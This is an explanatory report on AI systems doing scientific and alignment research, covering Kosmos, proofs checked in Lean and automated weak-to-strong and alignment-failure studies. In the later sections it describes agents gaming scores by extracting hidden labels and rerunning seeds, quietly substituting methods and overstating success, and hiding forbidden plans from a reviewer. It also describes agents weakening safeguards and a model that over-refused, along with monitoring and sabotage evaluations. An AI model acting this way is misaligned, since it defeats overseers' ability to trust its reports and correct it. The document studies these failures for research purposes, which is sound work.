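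Redoing the analyses behind a Kosmos report is much less work than the original research. A report contains three or four narratives, each with about 25 claims based on eight or nine agent runs. Mitchener and colleagues assume that an analysis takes an expert two hours, so if all those runs were analyses, repeating them would take at most 4 × 9 × 2 = 72 hours. By the same method, they estimate that a whole Kosmos run does about 4.1 months of expert work, or roughly 700 hours. But an average Kosmos run includes about 200 agent runs, and checking the few behind a narrative would not reveal a contrary result in one of the others. The scores don't cover such omissions either, and Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the scores also don't show whether Kosmos chose the analyses most likely to lead to something interesting.

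### The cooled mouse brains

The mouse study began with an experiment by Kamal and colleagues, who activated neurons that help control body temperature. Mice that cooled down as a result had smaller brain injuries than untreated mice. Mice that the researchers kept warm got no benefit, so the protection seemed to come from the cooling. To find out how the protection worked, the team measured small molecules in the brains of 17 mice. Kosmos received these measurements before the team published its findings.

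Kosmos found that the largest changes were in the metabolism of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Levels of several of the raw materials had fallen while levels of finished nucleotides had risen, as one would expect if cells were recycling used parts to save energy. Kamal and colleagues had reached the same conclusion. For the 15 molecules that changed most, the two analyses agreed almost perfectly on the size of the changes (*R*² = 0.998). This is good evidence that Kosmos did the analysis correctly, but it doesn't add to the evidence for recycling, because both analyses used the same 17 brains.

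Kosmos then considered a rival explanation, that the cells were making new nucleotides from scratch. It reasoned that the finished nucleotides should then correlate with their ingredients. It found no strong correlations and ruled this explanation out. This looks like unusually careful work, because agents in the experiments on evidence use rarely tested a hypothesis in more than one way.

Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data could not settle the question. They recorded how much of each molecule was present at one moment, whereas the rival explanation is about how fast cells make and use it. When production and use are in balance,

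amount present = amount made per minute / fraction used per minute.

If cells make 10 units of an ingredient per minute and use a tenth of the stock per minute, the stock settles at 100 units. If they make 20 units and use a fifth, it also settles at 100. Synthesis could therefore double without changing the amount of the ingredient. Researchers would have to follow the molecules over time to see the difference.

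The mistake was in deriving the prediction, where Kosmos relied on the auxiliary assumption that amounts reflect rates. A biochemist might notice this as soon as they saw what kind of data Kosmos had used. Other readers would see that Kosmos had tested and rejected a rival hypothesis, and might trust the conclusion more.

### Three hypotheses about radiation

Outside researchers have also tested Kosmos. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, checked three of its hypotheses about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. They compared the genes Kosmos had chosen with thousands of random choices from the same data.

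Kosmos's first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-damage genes before irradiation would show a stronger response from p53, a protein that reacts to such damage. Across four types of cell, the correlation was weak and in the wrong direction (−0.40). About 76 per cent of random sets of five genes had a correlation at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis refuted, but a reader could have seen from the sample size alone that the result neither refutes nor supports it. Four items can be ranked in 24 orders, and two of these either match a given ranking or reverse it, so a perfect correlation in either direction would arise by chance 2/24 ≈ 8 per cent of the time.

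The clearest success came from another hypothesis, which named two genes that might predict how breast cancer cells respond. One of them, OGT, did no better than many random genes. The other, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70 with the response across 16 types of cell, and only 39 of 10,000 random genes did as well. How impressive this is depends on how Kosmos found CDO1, because about 78 genes in a dataset of 20,000 would do as well, and a system that searched them all for strong correlations would be certain to find some. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they used the same datasets as Kosmos, so a chance pattern in the data would have passed their test too.

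The remaining hypothesis was that a score based on 12 genes could predict whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. Among 248 patients, about 61 per cent of the pairs that could be compared had the patient with the higher score relapse first, while guessing would give 50 per cent. Fewer than 2 per cent of random 12-gene scores did as well. But the hazard ratio, which measures how much the risk rises with each point of the score, was unremarkable, because 37 per cent of random scores had an effect at least as large. Nusrat and Nusrat therefore call the result ambiguous. The second comparison is hard to interpret unless all the scores are on the same scale, because a score that hardly varies between patients can have a large effect per point.

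Three hypotheses are far too few to estimate a success rate, so the study is more useful as an example of an easy check. Kosmos supports its hypotheses with fluent explanations drawn from the literature, which can make weak evidence look stronger. Comparing Kosmos's genes with random ones required only public data and a short program, and nobody had to judge whether the biological explanation was plausible.

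### A hypothesis tested in the laboratory

New evidence has to come from a new experiment. Robin, an earlier system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, generated hypotheses that people then tested on living cells. Several of Kosmos's developers are affiliated with FutureHouse. In a May 2025 report, Ali Ghareeb and colleagues describe using Robin to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

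After searching the literature, Robin proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina clear away debris. It suggested drugs that might do this and a way to test them on cultured cells. People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the data. One of the first drugs to work was an inhibitor of an enzyme called ROCK. Robin then suggested ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already prescribed for glaucoma. Ripasudil also made the cells clear more debris.

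Ripasudil could have failed this test, so the result is evidence that it affects cultured cells. Whether it would help patients also depends on whether clearing more debris slows the disease in a human eye, which the cell experiments could not test. They also could not show whether Robin had overlooked a better drug.

### Four attempts at a complete paper

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes an attempt to automate an entire machine-learning project. Six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the ideas, hypotheses, plans, evaluation, revisions and paper outline. Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments and drafted the text. Starting from more than 135 published papers, Trehan and Chopra narrowed the ideas down to four. Three failed during the experiments or evaluation. The fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems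 as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions.

Trehan and Chopra describe six recurring failures. The table sorts them by the stage where they did the most damage and counts running the experiments as execution.

| Stage | Failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deriving predictions | Too little knowledge of the field | An agent compared methods on a task with continuous controls, using a baseline built for discrete inputs |
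| Deriving predictions | Weak scientific taste | A plan assumed a fixed dataset for a method that has to learn by interacting with its environment |
| Execution | Bias towards training data | An agent kept using outdated commands despite instructions to use newer ones |
| Execution | Implementation drift | An agent replaced the planned method with a simpler one when training was slow |
| Execution | Loss of memory | An agent made up new settings instead of using those in the plan |
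| Weighing evidence | Overexcitement | Agents reported success despite obvious failures |

The categories overlap. Trehan and Chopra also saw too little knowledge and weak taste when agents proposed hypotheses and when they evaluated results. In one project, the agents went on to test a hypothesis even though their baseline performed 95 per cent below its established level, which made any comparison meaningless.

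Implementation drift starts as a failure of execution but can corrupt the later reasoning. One project was meant to combine a learned model of an environment with a planning method that searches through possible actions. After completing 1 per cent of the training steps, the agent ran into time limits and rewrote the program to use a simpler, more familiar method. If the experiment had gone on to produce a score, good or bad, it would not have been evidence about the original idea. A reviewer could catch the substitution by comparing the code with the plan, but might miss it if the paper still described the planned method.

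Trehan and Chopra traced some of the overexcitement to the files the agents used. When evaluating an experiment, the agents relied on summaries written while it was running and ignored the raw logs, so any optimism in the summaries carried over into the evaluation. The agents that wrote the papers exaggerated more, describing work as the first of its kind regardless of the results. Requiring an evaluator to start from the raw logs would remove one source of error, though the evaluator might still misread them.

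The accepted paper was about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. It reported that a method for detecting them, based on how much a model's answers vary in meaning, can fail when the model is more strongly aligned. One of the three AI reviewers identified no significant weaknesses, but the other two and the human reviewer objected to the paper's limited scope. The conference also audited the code.

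This success is weak evidence of what the system could have done alone. People helped to choose the idea and toned down the paper's claims, and the agents did not flag faulty output from one of its experiments until a person intervened. Trehan and Chopra also didn't measure how often each failure occurred, and much stronger models have appeared since, so their cases are mainly useful for showing where to look for failures.

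### A counterexample that anyone can check

In mathematics, people can sometimes confirm an AI's answer completely without knowing how the AI found it. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches or squashes space near each point. If the determinant is a constant other than zero, the map can be undone in a small region around any point. The conjecture was that the map could then be undone everywhere.

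In 2026 the AI model Fable helped to find a map in three dimensions for which this is false. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives it in full. It sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the three numbers

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*),

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so you can't tell from the result alone which of the three it came from. For example, the third coordinate of the result for the second point is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. A person can check the rest in a few minutes with algebra software.

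Finding the map was much harder. The determinant of a map like this could contain 1,329 nonconstant terms, all of which must cancel. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

This is the verification-generation asymmetry at its strongest, because checking the map is enough to confirm that it is a counterexample. Had the conjecture been true in three dimensions, the AI would have needed a general proof. The two-dimensional case is still open.

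### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis did need a general proof. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. Apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero is supposed to have a real part of exactly 1/2. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's Claude, written as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

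The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The communities followed a list of four questions from Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Each question covers something that the phrase "checked in Lean" leaves open.

People first had to confirm that the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. This was easy, because the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it. It is one line long but relies on other definitions in the library. Xena uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how a formal statement can go wrong. The theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version carelessly stated for natural numbers is false, since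 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The formal statement of the classification of the finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, is far longer and depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports no encounter with anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

The next task was to check that the code ran. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and got the same result. Compiling a proof can require a powerful computer. Xena's post describes running out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and having to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

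People also had to check that the code proved the right statement. Two independent programs compared the theorem in Alpöge's files with the one in Mathlib, and the two matched. This check matters because readers who don't look inside a paper's Lean files may easily assume that they prove its main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For a paper on a conjecture open since 1960, for instance, it proved only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered these main theorems.

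Finally, people had to trust the proof checker. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. Breitner had not seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to, but had written a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes ordinary set theory is sound. Con-leche accepted the Riemann proof, as did Lean's own checker and several others written in different programming languages. These checks used an exported copy of the proof that could not run any malicious code hidden in the original files.

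Once everything was ready, the checking was fast. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer. Another checker took 28 minutes. Some checks didn't finish, and people had to work out that this didn't indicate an error in the proof. For example, an older version of con-leche couldn't check the proof because it didn't support one of the definitions, and five files needed a higher limit on the number of steps.

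On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six checkers accepted it and that the theorem statements were unchanged. Nobody had to compare the two arguments, because each proof could be checked separately.

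Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright, and takes some results from the Lean code. Mathematicians can already rely on the theorem in their own work, but a checker does not show them which ideas in the proof matter or where else those ideas might apply, which they need to know to choose what to pursue next.

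### Why experiments have no such checker

The three points in the Jacobian counterexample refute the conjecture without any assumptions about instruments or mice. A prediction in biology needs such assumptions, and a proof checker can expose them but not test them. If Kosmos had written its argument about new nucleotides in Lean, with the premise that amounts reflect rates, the derivation could have passed every check whether or not the premise was true.

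A checker also cannot confirm that a measurement is what it is recorded as. When Kosmos mixed up the mice, its calculation could have been valid even though it used the wrong numbers. The expert found the mistake by going back to the data, but if the mix-up had happened in the laboratory, the data would have been wrong too.

An unreported result can also change a conclusion drawn from evidence, but it can't make a valid proof invalid. The counterexample would be just as good if Fable had tried a million maps before finding it. But if Kosmos tried 20,000 genes before choosing CDO1, the correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks.

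## Case reports from automated alignment research

Some alignment experiments produce a score that researchers trust enough to judge which method is better, although alignment experiments have no equivalent of a proof checker. Anthropic researchers have run two projects with such scores using automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments with little human help.

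### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers simulate this problem by having a small model label training examples, sometimes wrongly, and training a larger model on those labels. They look for a training method that makes the larger model much better than the small one. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes giving this problem to nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. The small model had 0.5 billion parameters and the larger one 4 billion, and their main task was to judge which of two chat replies was better.

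The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80 per cent of the time. A student that learns from the teacher and reaches 70 per cent has recovered half the gap, so it scores 0.5.

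Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best result was 0.23, which in this example would be an accuracy of 64.6 per cent. The agents reached 0.97, or 79.4 per cent, in five days. They worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 an hour. The comparison was uneven because the researchers were tuning known methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also worked about seven times as many hours as two people would in seven eight-hour days, though few laboratories could hire seven times as many alignment researchers for $18,000.

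Each agent worked in its own isolated sandbox, where it came up with a method, trained the student and sent the student's answers to a server, which held the correct labels and returned only a score. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum. One method, which scored 0.75, kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted the student's internal representation of the data, for instance because similar examples had the same label. Wen and colleagues found this idea alien, and they report that agents also succeeded in several directions that the team had expected to fail. The researchers might have rejected some of these ideas if they had screened the proposals by reading them.

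### How the ideas narrowed

When the agents chose their own directions, most soon converged on a few, such as self-training, in which the student learns from its own predictions. Wen and colleagues measured this by having Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families. In other runs, the researchers gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction to start from. These agents kept exploring a wider range of ideas, improved faster and finished with a higher score.

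More detailed guidance had the opposite effect. During development, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began. The ideas leaned heavily towards self-training, and many that sounded principled didn't work. Prescribing a fixed sequence of steps from idea to full experiment also did worse than prescribing none, because it led agents to start expensive training runs before checking an idea's premise. These comparisons come from small development runs, but they agree with the study by Si and colleagues, in which reviewers' opinions of untested ideas poorly predicted how they turned out.

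### How the agents gamed the score

Wen and colleagues had tried to make their tasks hard to cheat on, but they did not predict what the agents would do. In one task, the student had to judge whether answers to mathematics problems were correct. An agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and used that instead. In a coding task, agents wrote tests for the programs they were supposed to judge and ran them. Both tricks produced accurate labels and a high score, but neither involved learning from a weak teacher.

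Agents also extracted correct labels from the scoring server. An agent can change one answer, resubmit and see whether the score rises. If it does, the new answer is right. With 1,000 test examples, about 1,001 submissions would reveal every label. The agents did this only for the five examples they were least sure of, which in a test of that size could add at most half a percentage point to the accuracy. They also trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next model. Limiting submissions prevented these tricks only when the limit was as strict as around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

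Wen and colleagues concede that their test set had in effect become a validation set, because the agents could check their scores as often as they liked. The figure of 0.97 may therefore be somewhat too high. They had included test data from other sources, which should expose a method that works only on the data it was developed with. But on the mathematics and coding tasks, methods that relied on shortcuts also passed this test, because the patterns they relied on held in the new data too. The two sets of results were therefore correlated, and a reviewer who treated them as independent evidence would have been too confident.

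### From one dataset to another

A stricter test is whether a method works on a different task. Wen and colleagues applied two methods that agents had found on the chat task to mathematics and coding, adjusting only the methods' settings. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding. It relied on the student's answers before training, which were much less accurate for code.

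The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and corrects the doubtful ones. It had scored 0.78 in the small experiments. In production, the best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect this was their own fault, because the method relies on the model's own preferences to correct the labels, and they tried only one simple way of eliciting them. The result shows that a high score on small models is weak evidence that a method will help a large one, though a single trial can't establish that the agents' methods fail at scale.

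### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a larger project with stronger precautions. The researchers chose ten kinds of model misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and complying with jailbreaks. For each one, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small model. Each method could use about half an hour of training on one processor.

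The agents submitted trained models and never saw the test questions. A separate program tested each model on three to five benchmarks and measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score it had closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these figures, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closes 50 per cent of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 50 per cent, while one that closes 90, 60 and 0 per cent has the same ordinary average but scores zero.

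Using several benchmarks was essential. In one trial, Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. The team's best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0 per cent and −11.9 per cent on two others. The negative figure means the trained model did worse than the untrained one. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark also improved on their own benchmark, but almost none of the improvement carried over to others.

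When the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, their methods generalised much better. For each failure, the researchers held out one benchmark without telling the agents about it, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. From the leading methods for each failure, they then picked the one with the best held-out score and tested it with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios and tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns. The chosen methods made the models safer in almost every comparison, including on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The Petri results are a cleaner test than the held-out scores because the researchers didn't use them to choose the methods. But the auditor and judge were Claude models, like the agents, and might share some of their blind spots.

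Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to production. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit with only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This was much better than the earlier production trial, but the agents were optimising for the same kind of audit used in the final evaluation, so part of the gain may be specific to it.

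### Write-ups frozen before the results

Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper, without results, that described its method and explained why it should work. The system then froze the text so that agents couldn't invent a rationale afterwards. An AI monitor also compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the code did something materially different or the paper left out an important detail. A check like this could have caught Trehan and Chopra's agents when they quietly replaced a planned method with a simpler one.

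Freezing the papers doesn't prevent selection errors, though. If an agent writes 150 honest papers, one method can rank first by luck even though its paper is frozen and accurate.

Another monitor looked for cheating after each run and confirmed it for 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases an agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it had written training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer (some cases fall into two categories). Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and that was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The 2.4 per cent includes only what the monitor caught, and in the sabotage audits both people and AI systems missed most of the planted flaws. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

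### Thirty human ideas

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each researcher had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the ideas covered, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

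The human researchers could not test their ideas and revise them, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They also point out that the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. If every method were equally good and chance typically moved a score by 3 points, the highest of 150 scores would be about 8 points too high on average, while the highest of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, would be about 3 points too high. Chen and colleagues also trained each human idea three times, which further reduced the noise in the human scores.

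These caveats weaken the claim that agents have better ideas than experts, but a laboratory rarely has to choose between one untested idea from each. It can let agents try 150 methods for about $4 an hour each in model fees, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. If a reliable score is available, only one of the 150 methods needs to be good.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether people should choose the direction. They compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own, and the two groups did about equally well. In another trial, on jailbreaks, they gave each of a team's five agents a different human idea. The team started with a wider range of methods than teams without human ideas, but it lost this advantage within about 20 attempts and finished slightly behind them.

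This seems to conflict with the weak-to-strong project, where assigned directions clearly helped. But Wen and colleagues assigned broad directions and let the agents work out the details, whereas the August runs started from one fully specified method. Broad directions may help by leading agents to explore different approaches, while agents can drop a specific idea once something else scores better. The projects also used different models and tasks, so this explanation is only a guess.

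In the August study, a narrow search did not seem to hurt the score. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the proposed methods used the same basic approach, and the score still kept rising. But the score measures only the methods the agents tried. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge found surprising. The best surprising method for power seeking was far safer in the Petri audit than the method from the ordinary run, although the one for sycophancy was worse. So the ordinary search missed a better method in at least one case, and it took a second search to discover this.

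### Who did which part

The table shows how the two projects divided the work.

| Stage | Weak-to-strong project | Ten alignment failures |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis generation | Agents proposed the methods, from broad directions in the best runs | Agents proposed the methods, from human ideas in some comparison runs |
| Deriving predictions | Agents designed their experiments; people chose the datasets and the score | Agents designed the training; people chose the benchmarks, the held-out tests and the audits |
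| Weighing evidence | The score ranked the methods; people identified the cheating and tested transfer | The score ranked the methods; fixed checks and AI monitors rejected some; people interpreted the results |

People therefore decided what would count as success, which was the most important decision in deriving predictions. A formula then did most of the work of weighing the evidence, which is why Chen and colleagues consider this kind of research comparatively safe to automate. They cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument that automation is dangerous where flawed human judgement lets errors through, and reply that here a benchmark measures whether a fix works.

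A scoring formula accounts only for what researchers choose to measure, so it can miss excessive refusals. In two week-long runs on larger models, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour at once. The highest-scoring model in one run reached 48.0, but it failed a check that the researchers had added to catch models that refused too many harmless requests. The best model that passed scored 21.6. Without that check, the winner would have been a model that looked safer largely because it was less willing to help.

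The checks in the main study also considered each result separately. A method failed only if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and every reported method passed. But the score for following instructions fell on all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. If the training had no effect on this ability, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and the chance of ten falls would be

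0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1 per cent.

The training probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions. The ten methods used only five base models, so the results are not fully independent, but even five falls out of five would happen by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the harm from training appears in instruction following and that their check can only rule out a collapse. Someone still had to look at the ten results together to see the decline.

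### Does the result extend to other hypotheses?

Both projects are good evidence for delegating hypothesis generation when a trusted measure exists. Most of the 1,601 proposals were worse than the eventual winners, so the agents made many mistakes. But testing a poor proposal took only about half an hour of computing, and its score immediately showed that it was poor. In the expected loss, *e* was high, *c* was tiny, and *d* was close to 1.

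Without such a measure, the same agents would be much riskier. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, rare or too minor in today's models, which leaves agents with nothing to optimise. They also found it hard to predict which benchmark would lead to methods that generalise. Wen and colleagues similarly conclude from their own project that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations, a fuzzy task that both teams did themselves.

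The hypotheses in these projects were also unusually easy to test, because each one claimed that a certain training method would raise a score. A score is less useful for testing a hypothesis about why a model behaves as it does. For example, it would rise whether training had made a model safer or only better at recognising tests. In the runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that increased evaluation awareness, but they could do so only because people had already thought of this explanation. Their judge also read only the conversations, so it could have missed awareness that a model did not express in them.

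### Delegation inside the laboratories

Outside these experiments, laboratories also delegate a good deal of their everyday research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish the tasks that its researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also depended heavily on the type of work, with rates of 79 per cent for watching training runs for problems and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

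OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were coding of this kind, the overall success rate would be 52 per cent. If researchers learned to delegate three monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate would rise to 65.5 per cent with no improvement in the agents. Such a shift would be sensible, but the possibility of it makes the trend a poor measure of the agents' ability. A task that counts as a success may also contain an error nobody noticed.

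OpenAI's staff were less impressed by the agents' judgement than by their output. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers criticised the agents' judgement in interviews and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said that the coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. So agents seem to be taking on some hypothesis generation at OpenAI too, in a part of research where laboratories have clear measures of success.

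Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. It estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a broad request while a person supervises. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. No type of work was fully autonomous. Because Claude did both the research and the rating, the whole estimate could be affected if it misjudged its own contribution.

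Outsiders have trouble checking such claims. The evaluator METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, probably mostly because of help from AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers must largely trust how METR weighed it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

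There is little sign so far that models deliberately sabotage the research they help with. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports no unprompted sabotage by any model it tested, though the models could tell the test scenarios from real use when asked. However, EconoTimes reports that during ordinary work, two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI systems.

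Anthropic has automatic monitors that block dangerous actions and review finished work. According to IT之家, they stopped about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion agent decisions that Anthropic analysed for August. Each week they also flag about 100,000 transcripts for further review, and people read roughly the 50 most urgent. The monitors check for dangerous behaviour, not faulty reasoning, so if an agent sabotaged a project by quietly leaving a promising hypothesis out of its report, they would be unlikely to bring its transcript to a human reader.
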